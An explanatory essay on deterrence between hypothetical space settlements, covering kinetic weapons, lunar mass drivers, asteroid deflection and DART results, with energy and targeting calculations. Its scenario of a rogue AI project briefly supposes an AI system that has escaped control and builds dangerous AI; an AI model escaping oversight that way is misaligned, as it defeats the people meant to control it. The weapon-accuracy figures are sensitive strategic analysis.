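# Kinetic deterrence and the offense-defense balance among settlements in the solar system

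## What does deterrence between settlements mean?

Deterrence means keeping someone from an act by convincing them beforehand that they would lose more than they would gain. Most of the theory dates from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other with nuclear weapons but neither did. Kinetic deterrence would apply the same reasoning to settlements that may one day exist beyond Earth. A settlement is a lasting off-Earth community or installation, whether inhabited by people or run by machines, that can act as a political or strategic party. Its people would live in habitats, which are sealed, pressurized structures in free space or on a body such as the Moon or Mars. An enemy could attack these habitats with kinetic weapons, which destroy by the energy of their motion and need no explosive. Such a weapon could be a fast projectile, or an asteroid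 if someone changed its orbit to aim it at a target, which is the hostile form of asteroid redirection.

Suppose a settlement on Mars and a settlement on Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, can each wreck the other's habitats. They distrust each other but have agreed on a limit to dangerous AI. Then a third party, on a small asteroid that neither controls, starts to build a system beyond the limit. This is a rogue AI project, which is an attempt to build or run dangerous AI in defiance of an agreed or demanded limit, whether led by people or by an AI system that has escaped control.

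Mars and Ceres might deter each other and still have no threat that would stop the people on the asteroid. Trying to stop them could also end the peace between Mars and Ceres, because observers on Ceres would see Mars launching and might not know that the target was the asteroid.

### Punishment, denial and what they cost

A settlement can deter an attack by punishment, which means threatening severe retaliation, or by denial, which means making the attack likely to fail. *An introduction to deterrence by denial* (Rushby, 2025) traces the distinction to Glenn Snyder, who defined both terms in 1960. The standard nuclear example of punishment is the threat to destroy an attacker's cities if it destroys one's own. A nationwide missile defense attempts denial, because an attacker gains nothing by launching warheads that will not arrive. Mars could likewise deter Ceres by threatening to destroy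 domes there in retaliation, or by burying its own habitats and building interceptors.

Several of the theorists in Rushby's survey think denial is more reliable than punishment. Lawrence Freedman argues that a defender who carries out a denial threat gains control of the situation, while one who carries out a punishment is still trying to coerce the attacker. But the defender has to be able to afford denial, which depends on the offense-defense balance, the cost of a successful attack relative to the cost of a successful defense.

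Glenn Kent, an American air force general, made the comparison for nuclear war. His memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, recounts how he studied the full range of ways to limit the damage from a Soviet attack, from interceptors and warning systems to fallout shelters. He concluded that the Soviets could overwhelm any of these defenses by enlarging their attack, and that this would cost less than the defenses did. American policy then shifted from limiting damage towards ensuring retaliation.

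In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis divided the offense-defense balance into two questions. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar that the other side spends on forces for attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike or to absorb the blow. The answers often go together, but not in the nuclear case. Jervis argued that defense was impossible, yet neither superpower had an incentive to strike first in a crisis, because the victim would destroy the attacker in turn. Deterring a direct attack on the United States cost less than one percent of its national product. So a finding that projectiles cost less than shields would not settle whether Mars and Ceres are safe from each other.

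### Why retaliation has to survive

"To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," Wohlstetter wrote in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). This ability to retaliate effectively during or after an enemy's attack is called second-strike capability. Wohlstetter strongly rejected the view, held by many informed people in the 1950s, that two sides with nuclear weapons would deter each other automatically.

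Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, listed six things a retaliatory force must do: operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, make the decision to retaliate and communicate it to the crews, reach enemy territory, penetrate its active defenses, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. A journalist had claimed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a country with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter answered that each bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving, even if the bombers were kept at ten separate bases in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater.

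An exposed force can attract the attack it was meant to deter. According to a lecture by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), the United States had bombers lined up for take-off in the Philippines in 1941 to deter Japan, but they made an attractive target, and Japan struck them first.

Suppose the people on Mars and Ceres are vulnerable but their weapons can survive an attack. If Mars attacks, it kills many people on Ceres, but Ceres can still do the same to Mars. Mars therefore gains nothing by striking first, and Ceres, knowing this, can wait to see whether an alarm is false. If the weapons are vulnerable too, Mars may destroy Ceres's launchers and escape retaliation by striking first, and it may lose its own launchers if it waits. Ceres faces the same choice and knows that Mars does. Either settlement could then start a war that neither wants, because it suspects the other is about to attack out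 of the same suspicion.

First-strike advantage measures this pull by how much a party reduces its expected loss if it attacks first instead of suffering the first attack. Missiles with several warheads show how technology can create this advantage. In an invented example, each side has 100 missiles in silos, and destroying one silo takes two warheads. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker uses up its whole force to destroy 50 silos, and the other side still has 50 missiles. If every missile carries ten, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80. Jervis worried about this effect of such missiles.

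Crisis stability is the condition in which no party gains by attacking first, even when it fears war. Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense in the New START arms talks, defined it in nearly the same way, as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). Missile submarines are its classic source because an enemy cannot find them and so cannot destroy them. According to The Defense Post (2024), the balance proved less delicate than Wohlstetter feared because the United States deployed Polaris submarine missiles and land-based Minuteman missiles from 1960.

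Neither disarmament nor missile defense necessarily makes deterrence more stable. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, concluded that cutting American and Soviet arsenals would by itself do little for stability and might reduce it, because the types and posture of the weapons mattered more than their number. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, found that nationwide missile defenses, deployed in competition with the other side's missiles, generally eroded stability. For example, a defense too thin to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles an enemy has left after a first strike, so the side that has it does better by striking first.

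Deterrence therefore depends on which assets are vulnerable. Cold War planners could leave cities exposed and hide the weapons at sea. A small settlement might keep its launchers, crews, power and air in one place, so a single strike could destroy both the population held hostage and the weapons needed to retaliate. Size also affects how a settlement responds to warnings. Jervis observed that states are harder to kill than people, and that a state that can survive a surprise attack need not react to the first ambiguous sign of a threat. A settlement of a few thousand people behind pressure walls would be more like a person than a state in this respect. Thomas Schelling, the economist most closely associated with the idea of nuclear stability, argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that a force able to survive was perhaps the most important requirement, partly because it puts its owner in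 a better position against accidental and false-alarm attacks. A settlement that could not tell a natural impact from a hostile one would badly need that protection.

### Jervis's four worlds

The security dilemma is that many of the steps that make one state safer make other states less safe. Jervis argued that its severity depends largely on whether offense or defense has the advantage and whether an observer can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones. These two variables combine to give four possible worlds, and he described a nuclear version of each.

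| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell offense from defense** | Doubly dangerous. Both sides rely on vulnerable weapons aimed at each other's weapons. | A security dilemma, but both sides may still find compatible ways to be safe. Both rely on well-protected land missiles with single warheads and think limited nuclear war impossible. |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Both rely on missile submarines, and anti-submarine methods work very well. | Doubly stable. Both rely on missile submarines that the other cannot hunt down, and nobody takes limited nuclear war seriously. |

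When offense has the advantage and observers can't tell it from defense, even a party that only wants to keep what it has will behave like an aggressor, because attacking is the best way to protect itself. Where observers can tell the two apart, a peaceful party can arm without alarming anyone, and an aggressor reveals its intentions by what it builds. This distinction looks hard to make for settlements in space. A spacecraft that can push a dangerous asteroid off course could perhaps push a harmless one onto a target, and a neighbor who saw the spacecraft depart would learn little about its purpose.

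Deterrence also reverses the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive". Jervis noted that when neither side can protect its people, a weapon useful only for hitting cities is defensive, because its owner can credibly use it only in retaliation. Anything that would protect its owner's population is offensive, because it would free the owner to attack. By this logic, a new shield over the habitats on Mars might frighten settlers on Ceres more than a new launcher would.

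Leaders' beliefs about the offense-defense balance can matter as much as the balance itself. Before 1914 European governments thought the offense had a great advantage, and they behaved much as they would have in the doubly dangerous world. In fact, trenches and machine guns favored the defense so heavily that, according to Jervis, the period would have been doubly stable if governments had understood the technology. He thought leaders were lucky to make the opposite mistake in the 1950s. Both sides' bombers and missiles were vulnerable, and the period would have been more dangerous if leaders had recognized this and felt pressure to shoot first.

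In *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, Townsend (2020) makes a similar complaint about Earth orbit, where officials assume that offense dominates but he finds the balance nearly neutral. He also describes a refinement by the political scientist Charles Glaser, which adds each side's motives and what each knows of the other's. Arming can prevent a war if the neighbor is greedy, but it can start a needless arms race if the neighbor wants only safety. The four worlds are therefore a way of sorting cases, and placing Mars and Ceres among them requires separate facts about weapons, warning and intentions.

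### Threatening the third party

If Mars and Ceres deter each other, each is deterring attacks on itself. The AI project has attacked nobody and has already begun, so threatening it to make it stop would be compellence, the word Schelling coined for forcing an adversary to change its behavior. Jervis allows that compellence may be harder than deterrence. The closest proposal on Earth is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI.

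West Berlin during the Cold War is a partial precedent. The United States had promised to protect the city, although it lay deep inside East Germany. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) revisits a memo that Schelling sent to President Kennedy in July 1961. Schelling advised that any nuclear use should aim to raise the Soviet leaders' sense of risk, and that destroying the target was incidental. Paul Nitze, a senior American defense official, saw the flaw in this advice. If the United States used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, the Americans would answer with twelve, and at some point somebody would decide to take the advantages of a real first strike.

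Gavin's larger complaint is that Schelling recommended stability through mutual vulnerability and coercion through deliberate risk at about the same time, though the two often conflict. Mars would face that conflict. Putting weapons on alert and firing a warning shot might make its threat to the asteroid believable, but would also give Ceres reason to worry about its own launchers.

### Delta-v, gravity wells and light delay

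Three pieces of textbook physics shape everything that such parties could do to one another. Delta-v is a change in velocity, the usual measure of how hard a manoeuvre in space is. A spacecraft coasts for most of its journey, so what a trip costs depends more on the changes of speed and direction than on the distance. For a rocket the price rises steeply:

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

where $v_e$ is the speed of the exhaust, $m_0$ the mass with propellant and $m_1$ the mass without it. With exhaust at 4.5 km/s, close to the best that chemical engines achieve, a delta-v of 4.5 km/s requires a starting mass 2.7 times the final one. Doubling the delta-v raises that figure to 7.4.

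A gravity well is the region around a massive body that takes substantial energy to leave. Escape speed, the speed needed to leave the surface for good, ignoring air resistance, is about 11.2 km/s for Earth, 5.0 km/s for Mars, 2.4 km/s for the Moon and 0.5 km/s for Ceres. An object that falls from far away onto an airless body hits the surface at that body's escape speed or faster.

Light delay is the time a signal or an image takes to cross space, and no technology can shorten it. Between Earth and the Moon it is 1.3 seconds. Between Mars and Ceres it is roughly ten minutes when the two are close and more than half an hour when they are on opposite sides of the Sun. Each therefore sees the other as it was that long ago, and anyone who asks a question in a crisis waits twice the delay for an answer.

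### What evidence there is

No self-sufficient settlement exists. The people who live in space today are small crews on stations in low Earth orbit, and they depend on supplies from the ground. Nobody has fought, deterred or negotiated with a settlement, so every claim about how one would behave is an inference from something else:

- Physics, which fixes energies, travel times and signal delays. This is the firmest evidence, though it is silent on what anyone would choose to do.
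- Planetary-defense tests, above all NASA's DART mission, which in 2022 hit a small asteroid with a spacecraft and changed its orbit around a larger one. It was an experiment in deflection, with no adversary.
- Experience and strategy from Earth orbit. Rice (2023), in *Deterrence and Space Strategy*, lists satellites destroyed by China in 2007, the United States in 2008, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021. Each state hit its own satellite, so these events prove a capability and reveal nothing about how a victim would respond.
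- Nuclear deterrence theory and Cold War history. Gavin doubts that its founders read earlier history well, and he adds that it was never clear how hard stability is to achieve or whether it is always desirable.
- Published argument about settlements, asteroids and AI, which is worth as much as its premises.

Deterrence between settlements is closer to nuclear deterrence in its stakes, but closer to the deterrence of attacks on satellites in attribution and the limits of defensive measures. *Space Deterrence* (Harrison, Jackson and Shackelford, 2009), a study of attacks on satellites, found no counterpart in orbit to mutual assured destruction, because losing satellites would not threaten the existence of the United States. Losing its habitats would threaten the existence of a settlement. The study calls analogies from the nuclear standoff "suggestive, but not conclusive". It also notes that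 all evidence of this type is weak because, when no attack comes, deterrence may have worked or nobody may have been going to attack.

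## How destructive are projectiles dropped or launched from space?

When a kinetic weapon hits something, the energy of its motion turns into heat, pressure and flying debris. For each kilogram that energy is

$$\frac{E}{m} = \frac{1}{2}v^2$$

where $v$ is the projectile's speed relative to whatever it hits. Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the energy. The usual yardstick is TNT, which by convention releases 4.184 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram. At 3 km/s a projectile carries 4.5 MJ per kilogram, about the same as TNT. At 11 km/s, roughly Earth's escape speed, it carries 60.5 MJ, or 14 times as much as TNT. At 20 km/s, a typical speed for an asteroid hitting Earth, the multiple is 48.

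A 10-tonne mass moving at 11 km/s carries 60.5 MJ of kinetic energy per kilogram, or 605,000 MJ in total, which equals about 145 tonnes of TNT. Matching 13 kilotons, at the low end of estimates for the Hiroshima bomb, would require about 900 tonnes at that speed, roughly twice the mass of the International Space Station.

Gravity alone produces slower impacts on smaller bodies. An object that lands at the Moon's escape speed has only about 0.7 times the energy of an equal mass of TNT, and at Ceres's escape speed only 0.03 times. To hit Ceres hard, an attacker would have to use engines or exploit the relative speeds of bodies on different orbits around the Sun, which are already several kilometres per second.

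### What an atmosphere takes away

*Space Weapons Earth Wars* (Preston, Johnson and colleagues, 2002), a RAND study for the US Air Force, calculated what would happen to solid tungsten spheres that entered Earth's atmosphere at 11 km/s. The formula above gives the spheres' energies before entry.

| Mass of sphere | Energy before entry (tonnes of TNT) | Speed at the ground | Energy at the ground (tonnes of TNT) |
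|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tonnes | 145 | 3.7 km/s | 17 |
| 34 tonnes | 490 | 5.4 km/s | 124 |
| 80 tonnes | 1,160 | 6.5 km/s | 422 |

The 10-tonne sphere loses almost nine tenths of its energy on the way down. About 10 tonnes of air lie above each square metre of Earth's surface, and a projectile slows sharply once it has pushed aside a mass of air comparable to its own. The 10-tonne sphere is a metre across and meets about 9 tonnes of air on its slanting path. The 80-tonne sphere is twice as wide and meets about 37 tonnes, less than half its own mass. Smaller objects lose a larger share of their energy because mass shrinks faster than cross-section. Preston and colleagues note that a one-gram meteoroid can survive the fall but settles like dust, while meteoroids that dig craters weigh at least around 300 tonnes.

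The Moon, Ceres and habitats in free space have no atmosphere to slow a projectile, so even a one-gram grain arrives at full speed. Mars has only a little protection, with about 160 kg of air above each square metre. A one-kilogram tungsten ball would pass through about 0.3 kg of that air and keep most of its speed, while a one-gram ball would pass through nearly three times its own mass and slow down a great deal. Studies of bombardment from space nearly always assume a target on Earth, so they understate what a small projectile could do to most settlements.

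### Weapons in Earth orbit

In 1946, before the first satellite was launched, a RAND report quoted by Preston and colleagues suggested that a satellite could be brought down on a target. SOFREP's *'Rods from God'* traces the better-known version, a bundle of tungsten rods, to a 1950s RAND proposal and to the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle, who popularized it. The US Air Force listed "hypervelocity rod bundles" among possible future weapons in 2003. According to popular accounts, such weapons could strike at less than 15 minutes' notice, with effects close to those of a nuclear bomb.

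RAND's analysis is much more sober. It argues neither for nor against space weapons, and its figures are engineering estimates for a system nobody had built. Preston and colleagues found these limits:

- **Response time.** A weapon has to enter the atmosphere steeply to stay accurate and keep its speed, which favours high orbits. From there it would take two to three hours from the start of an attack to the destruction of the target.
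- **Numbers.** Satellites keep moving, so most are out of reach of any given target. About six weapons would have to be in orbit for each one in reach. Interceptors for missile defense, which have only minutes to act, would need dozens.
- **Cost.** Putting a weapon into orbit and bringing it down again takes about as much effort as a large intercontinental missile. The fuel would weigh some 50 times as much as the weapon. For bombs delivered by aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, the reported figure was 40.
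- **Predictability.** Changing an orbit substantially takes so much fuel that it is rarely practical. An opponent willing to pay for surveillance could find the weapons, predict their positions and attack them before they released anything.

The weapons would also suit few targets, since each does nearly all its damage along its line of flight. They could work against missile silos, large ships and tall buildings, but not runways or deep bunkers. Preston and colleagues thought the United States would have little interest in them because it could already destroy such targets by other means. A country without a long-range air force or navy might find them more useful, and a few dozen could threaten American ships.

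David Harris and James Toomey, writing for Dauntless Space after April 2022, were more dismissive. They assumed an inert one-tonne weapon kept in either low or geostationary orbit. From low orbit, it would take 46 to 92 minutes to reach its target and hit with the energy of about 0.7 tonnes of TNT, comparable to a cruise missile. From geostationary orbit, 35,800 km up, where a satellite keeps pace with Earth's rotation, it would take about four hours and deliver about 1.3 tonnes. Without air resistance, the same fall would end at 10.3 km/s and deliver over 12 tonnes, so their assumptions imply that the weapon loses about nine tenths of its energy to the atmosphere.

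They also doubted the rods' value against bunkers, because penetration peaks at around 1 km/s. The physicist Richard Garwin had explained in a set of slides, *Space Weapons* (Garwin, 2004), that a rod has finite strength, so beyond a certain speed, going faster doesn't make it penetrate deeper.

Harris and Toomey estimate that launching the geostationary weapon would cost $23,800 per kilogram of TNT equivalent, compared with $4,156 per kilogram of warhead for a Tomahawk cruise missile. This is their weakest objection because it assumes a launch price of $62 million for a Falcon 9 rocket, and a sixfold fall in price would remove the difference. Their political objection does not depend on prices. Other states could not easily tell whether a weapons platform held an inert rod or a nuclear bomb, which is a severe form of Jervis's problem of telling one kind of weapon from another.

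Orbital rods would be a poor weapon against most settlements because they rely on gravity for their speed, and orbits around small bodies are slow. A satellite in low lunar orbit moves at about 1.7 km/s, so each kilogram dropped from it would carry about a third of the energy of a kilogram of TNT. The energy would be negligible around Ceres. Projectiles would have to come from farther away to hit these settlements at high speed.

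### Launching mass from the Moon

The Moon is the most discussed launch site for projectiles. It has plenty of rock, no air and a shallow gravity well. A projectile needs only 2.4 km/s to leave, which takes 2.8 MJ per kilogram. Earth's gravity then speeds it up to about 11 km/s, so it reaches the top of the atmosphere with roughly 20 times the energy the launch gave it. Ceres's weak gravity would add almost no energy to a projectile aimed there.

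Most designs replace the rocket with a track or barrel that accelerates the load electromagnetically, so the engine and its energy supply stay on the ground. Hermann Oberth, a pioneer of rocketry, proposed an early version, a lunar catapult. *Electromagnetic Launch of Lunar Material*, a history from a NASA volume, describes a proposal by an inventor named Northrup to send two people around the Moon from an electromagnetic launcher on Earth. In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), lunar colonists use such a device to bombard Earth with rocks.

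The Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill coined the term "mass driver" in the 1970s for his electromagnetic launcher. The Space Studies Institute's *Mass Drivers. From the ones who actually made the real ones* objects to applying the term to any electromagnetic launcher, as people now do. O'Neill intended his for construction rather than as a weapon. According to David, in *Companies like SpaceX want electromagnetic catapults on the moon*, he planned to throw baseball-sized pieces of ore into space as material for colonies and solar power satellites. He built a first prototype at MIT with Henry Kolm and student volunteers, and later models suggested that a launcher 160 metres long could throw material off the Moon. The colony design in *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony*, a 1976 MIT study, relied on such a launcher to move about a million tonnes of ore. In another article, David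 reports that O'Neill and Kolm's group thought their laboratory system could be scaled up to several kilometres and deliver 600,000 tons a year.

Interest in lunar mass drivers has revived. In February 2026 Elon Musk called for one to launch satellites built in a factory on the Moon, and Chinese researchers have proposed launchers that spin the load on a rotating arm. Sonntag (2026) gives the fullest military assessment in *Strategic Implications of Lunar Mass Drivers as a Dual-Use Technology*, a report for the American Foreign Policy Council, and urges the United States to build a mass driver before China does. Sonntag told David that no design is yet ready for industrial use, though he thinks a commercially relevant one could be ready by the mid-2030s.

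In his example, a launcher for one-tonne loads would weigh about 372 tonnes, including its power supply and cooling. Delivering it would take four large landers and 44 rocket launches from Earth, counting the tankers needed to refuel the landers. With 350 kilowatts of power, it could fire every two hours. Firing every two minutes would take 20 megawatts and another lander full of solar panels. The launcher would also need mines and refineries to supply its loads. A small outpost could not improvise all this, but a settlement whose economy relied on exporting material might already have it.

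Sonntag argues that the same machine would be "an unassailable, undetectable first-strike platform". He assumes that course corrections use up half of a one-tonne slug and that the rest hits Earth at 3.7 km/s. The impact would release 3,400 MJ, equivalent to 0.8 tonnes of TNT and nearly double his figure for a Tomahawk.

His numbers do not support the claim about his example launcher, which stores 1.82 gigajoules per shot. If all of that energy went into the one-tonne load, the load would leave at 1.9 km/s, fast enough to orbit the Moon but too slow to escape it. Reaching Earth would take at least 50% more energy, a smaller load, or a rocket stage.

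The claim that the launcher would be "unassailable" is also doubtful. Sonntag proposes to cover it with lunar soil and armor, and he is right that an attack from Earth would take days to arrive. But 20 megawatts of solar power would need about 50,000 square metres of panels even at 30 percent efficiency, and both the panels and the radiators would have to stay exposed. Sonntag thinks the launcher would be most vulnerable during construction, when a rival could sabotage it with rovers, tamper with parts on Earth or interfere with its control software.

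### Comparison with nuclear warheads

Nuclear warheads release far more energy per kilogram than projectiles. Sonntag puts the American W87 at under 300 kg and about 300 kilotons, which is at least a million times the energy of the same mass of TNT. A projectile would have to travel at about 2,900 km/s, nearly one percent of the speed of light, to carry as much energy per kilogram. At 11 km/s, about 21,000 tonnes of rock would match one W87, before any losses to the air. Some asteroids are that massive, which is why they attract attention as weapons, but no proposed launcher throws that much mass in one piece.

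Rapid fire does little to close the gap with nuclear weapons. If a mass driver hit Earth every two minutes with Sonntag's 0.8 tonnes of TNT per shot, it would need about 22 days to deliver 13 kilotons. At one shot every two hours, it would need more than three and a half years. If it launched nuclear warheads instead of slugs, a single load could carry two or three W87s.

The comparison is less lopsided on an airless body, where a nuclear weapon does less damage and a projectile does more. Much of a nuclear weapon's destructive power on Earth comes from the blast wave, which needs air. A bomb that went off on the surface would still dig a crater, shake the ground and kill with radiation, but one that missed by some distance would do far less damage than on Earth.

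A small projectile has to hit its target, while a large warhead can miss by hundreds of metres and still destroy most targets on Earth. Over a three-day flight from the Moon, an error of one centimetre per second at launch would make the projectile miss by about 2.6 km, even before gravity magnifies the error. The projectile therefore needs some means of steering.

Nuclear missiles on Earth can strike sooner than kinetic weapons in space. They can reach another continent in about half an hour, while weapons in Earth orbit take one to four hours and anything thrown from the Moon takes days. Between Mars and Ceres this advantage would disappear, because a warhead and a slug on the same rocket would arrive at the same time. Access to warheads would matter more there. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons from orbit and from celestial bodies, and a settlement would need either its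 own weapons industry or secret shipments from Earth, which Sonntag expects intelligence agencies to notice. By contrast, a settlement that moves heavy freight already has most of what it needs for a kinetic attack.

A mass driver also has the advantage of being reusable. A nuclear missile works once, and a rod dropped from orbit has to be replaced by another launch, but a mass driver can fire again for as long as it has power, working parts and rock. Its owner would not have to use up a fixed stockpile in the first exchange, but would depend on one large, immobile machine surviving that exchange.

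## Can an asteroid be turned into a usable weapon?

The lunar launcher in Sonntag's example throws one tonne at a time. An asteroid 100 metres across weighs more than a million tonnes and already moves at several kilometres per second relative to most things it might hit, so an attacker would only have to change its course. Writers on space have disagreed since the 1960s about whether anyone could turn an asteroid into a usable weapon.

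### The deflection dilemma

Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox proposed "planetoid bombs" in *Islands in Space* (1964). They hoped for an "ultimate deterrent", according to *The dawn of the age of DART*, a 2023 essay in The Space Review by the political scientist Daniel Deudney. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, a report for philanthropists, gives the idea's Cold War nickname, "Ivan's Hammer", and corrects the common belief that the astronomer Carl Sagan was the first to raise the possibility, in 1992.

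Carl Sagan popularized the idea that asteroids could be used as weapons. In 1994 he and the radar astronomer Steven Ostro described a "deflection dilemma", in which a technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. They judged deliberate misuse more likely than a natural impact, and urged delay in testing and deploying the technology, and even in surveying asteroids.

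The argument against building a deflection system compares the chance of a natural impact with the chance of a deliberate one, which nobody knows how to estimate. Preston and colleagues, whose RAND study includes an appendix on asteroids as weapons, estimate that bodies 100 to a few hundred metres across hit Earth about once every few thousand years. If the interval is 3,000 years, the chance in any one century is about 3 percent, and a perfect deflection system would do net harm only if it raised the chance of an equally bad deliberate impact by more than 3 percentage points. Kilometre-sized bodies hit Earth about once in half a million years, or 0.02 percent per century, so for them even a slight chance of misuse would outweigh the benefit.

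James Oberg, an advocate of planetary defense, answered that hitting a chosen target is harder than avoiding one. Deudney sided with Sagan in *Dark Skies* (2020), a book arguing against settling space. In his essay he distinguishes three uses of asteroid redirection: protecting Earth, supplying construction material, and destroying things. He argues that, to a first approximation, these differ only in the intentions of whoever redirects the asteroid. He compares NASA's DART test with the first controlled nuclear fission, in 1942. But he notes that fear of Nazi Germany drove the bomb project to completion in three years, while planetary defense has little money and moves slowly.

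### How much energy an asteroid carries

Suppose a stony asteroid has a density of 2,500 kg per cubic metre and hits at 20 km/s. The energy formula from the previous section gives these values:

| Diameter | Mass | Energy (TNT equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1,300 tonnes | 63 kilotons |
| 30 m | 35,000 tonnes | 1.7 megatons |
| 100 m | 1.3 million tonnes | 63 megatons |
| 300 m | 35 million tonnes | 1,700 megatons |
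| 1 km | 1.3 billion tonnes | 63,000 megatons |

The largest nuclear weapon ever tested released 50 megatons. Preston and colleagues give median entry speeds at Earth of 13 to 17 km/s, which would reduce an asteroid's impact energy by roughly 30 to 60 percent compared with an impact at 20 km/s. Bodies in the asteroid belt typically collide at about 5 km/s, which would reduce it by a factor of 16.

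Founders Pledge reproduces a table from *Dark Skies* with much larger figures: 4 million megatons for asteroids of 100 to 300 metres and 8 million for those of 300 to 500 metres. No single asteroid of either size could release that much energy. At the density and speed used here, 4 million megatons would require a body 4 km across. The figures would make sense as totals for all near-Earth asteroids in each class, since about 8,000 bodies of 200 metres would together release 4 million megatons, and about 2,000 bodies of 400 metres would release 8 million. Founders Pledge does not give that explanation, and the figures should not be used for a single impact.

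Deudney's essay also seems to overstate the destructive potential of near-Earth objects, which it puts at seven or eight orders of magnitude above that of all nuclear weapons. The *Dark Skies* table gives 13,000 megatons for those weapons, and seven orders of magnitude more would require a body about 130 km across. The largest known near-Earth asteroid is less than 40 km wide.

Asteroids from a few tens of metres to a few hundred metres wide would be useful for an attack on Earth. One that exploded over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908, with an energy that Deudney puts at 15 to 30 megatons, felled trees across about 2,500 square kilometres. Preston and colleagues rule out asteroids above about a kilometre because nobody would believe a threat of mass extinction. Small stony asteroids break up high in the atmosphere. In 1997, one about 2 metres wide exploded 36 km above El Paso with the energy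 of some 500 tonnes of TNT and only startled people.

Smaller asteroids can threaten settlements that have no atmosphere to protect them. A ten-metre stone that would break up harmlessly over Earth would reach the surface of the Moon or Ceres intact, and at 5 km/s it would release the energy of about 4 kilotons of TNT. An attacker who wanted to destroy one settlement could therefore move a thousandth of the mass required to attack Earth with a 100-metre body.

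### Why missing is easier than hitting

A small push along an asteroid's direction of travel changes how long it takes to go round the Sun. On a nearly circular orbit, if the speed rises by some small fraction, the period lengthens by three times that fraction, because the asteroid moves out to a larger orbit. It then arrives late, and later still on each circuit. After a time $t$ the displacement along the orbit is roughly

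$$\Delta s \approx 3\,\Delta v\,t$$

We can check this rule against DART's results, because the rule also applies to a moon orbiting an asteroid. Dimorphos, the moon that DART hit, circled its parent at about 17 cm/s. The impact slowed it by 2.7 mm/s, or 1.6 percent. By the rule, its period should have shortened by a little under 5 percent, and astronomers measured a decrease of 4.6 percent.

Moving an asteroid by one Earth radius over ten years takes a modest delta-v of about 0.7 cm/s. A defender does not need to be exact, because a push twice as strong as planned makes the asteroid miss by twice as much.

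An attacker has far less room for error. To place an asteroid within a kilometre of a chosen point ten years later, without correcting its course on the way, the attacker must control its speed to about one micrometre per second, or 30 metres per year. Hitting a settlement one kilometre across therefore requires more than 6,000 times the precision needed to hit Earth at any point. Preston and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for targets on Earth. They find that a 1 percent error in the delta-v could shift the impact by about 1,000 km, and that accuracy of a few kilometres needs control to about one part in 100,000. They compare this with simple ballistic missiles, so they do not think it impossible.

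The attacker also has to know where the asteroid is and what else is pushing it. RAND puts the error in measuring a distant space probe's speed by radio at about 0.1 mm/s. That error alone would put the asteroid's predicted position off by about 95 km after ten years, though longer tracking would reduce this. Sunlight also changes the asteroid's path, because the asteroid absorbs it and gives off the heat unevenly. This can move a body a few hundred metres wide by tens of kilometres in a decade, depending on its spin and surface. Later corrections would relax all these requirements, but the attacker would have to keep equipment working at the asteroid for years, where others could see it.

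The rule is only approximate. It fails for very elongated orbits, and a close pass by a planet can greatly magnify a small change and any error in it.

### What DART and Hera found

All of this is calculation, apart from one experiment. On 26 September 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 151 metres wide, at just over 6 km/s. NASA chose Dimorphos because it orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos, and the two regularly eclipse each other as seen from Earth. Telescopes on the ground could time the orbit from the resulting dips in brightness, so the experiment needed only one spacecraft.

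The orbit had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes. Thomas, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact*, found that it became 33 minutes shorter, with an uncertainty of one minute. If Dimorphos had simply absorbed the spacecraft's momentum, the change would have been about 7 minutes. The rest came from debris, as a momentum balance from *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact* (2026) shows:

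$$M\,\Delta v = m\,U - p_{\text{ej}}$$

Here $M$ is the asteroid's mass after the impact, $m$ and $U$ are the spacecraft's mass and velocity, and $p_{\text{ej}}$ is the net momentum of the debris that escapes. The debris flies back roughly the way the spacecraft came, so subtracting its momentum makes the push on the asteroid larger. Researchers measure this effect with a momentum enhancement factor, β, which is 1 if no debris escapes and 2 if the debris doubles the push.

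*Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos* (Cheng, Agrusa and Barbee, 2023) reports that the impact slowed Dimorphos along its orbit by 2.70 ± 0.10 mm/s. The estimate of β, the asteroid's change in momentum divided by the spacecraft's momentum, ranges from 2.2 to 4.9 because the mass of Dimorphos was not well known, and a heavier asteroid would have needed a larger push to slow down as much.

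That uncertainty is a bigger problem for an attacker than for a defender. A defender can plan for a β of 2, because a higher value would only help. An attacker who relied on a single impact and was wrong about β by a factor of two would in many cases miss even Earth, let alone a settlement. Even the uncertainty in the measured speed change, 0.10 mm/s, is a hundred times the tolerance for hitting a one-kilometre target after ten years.

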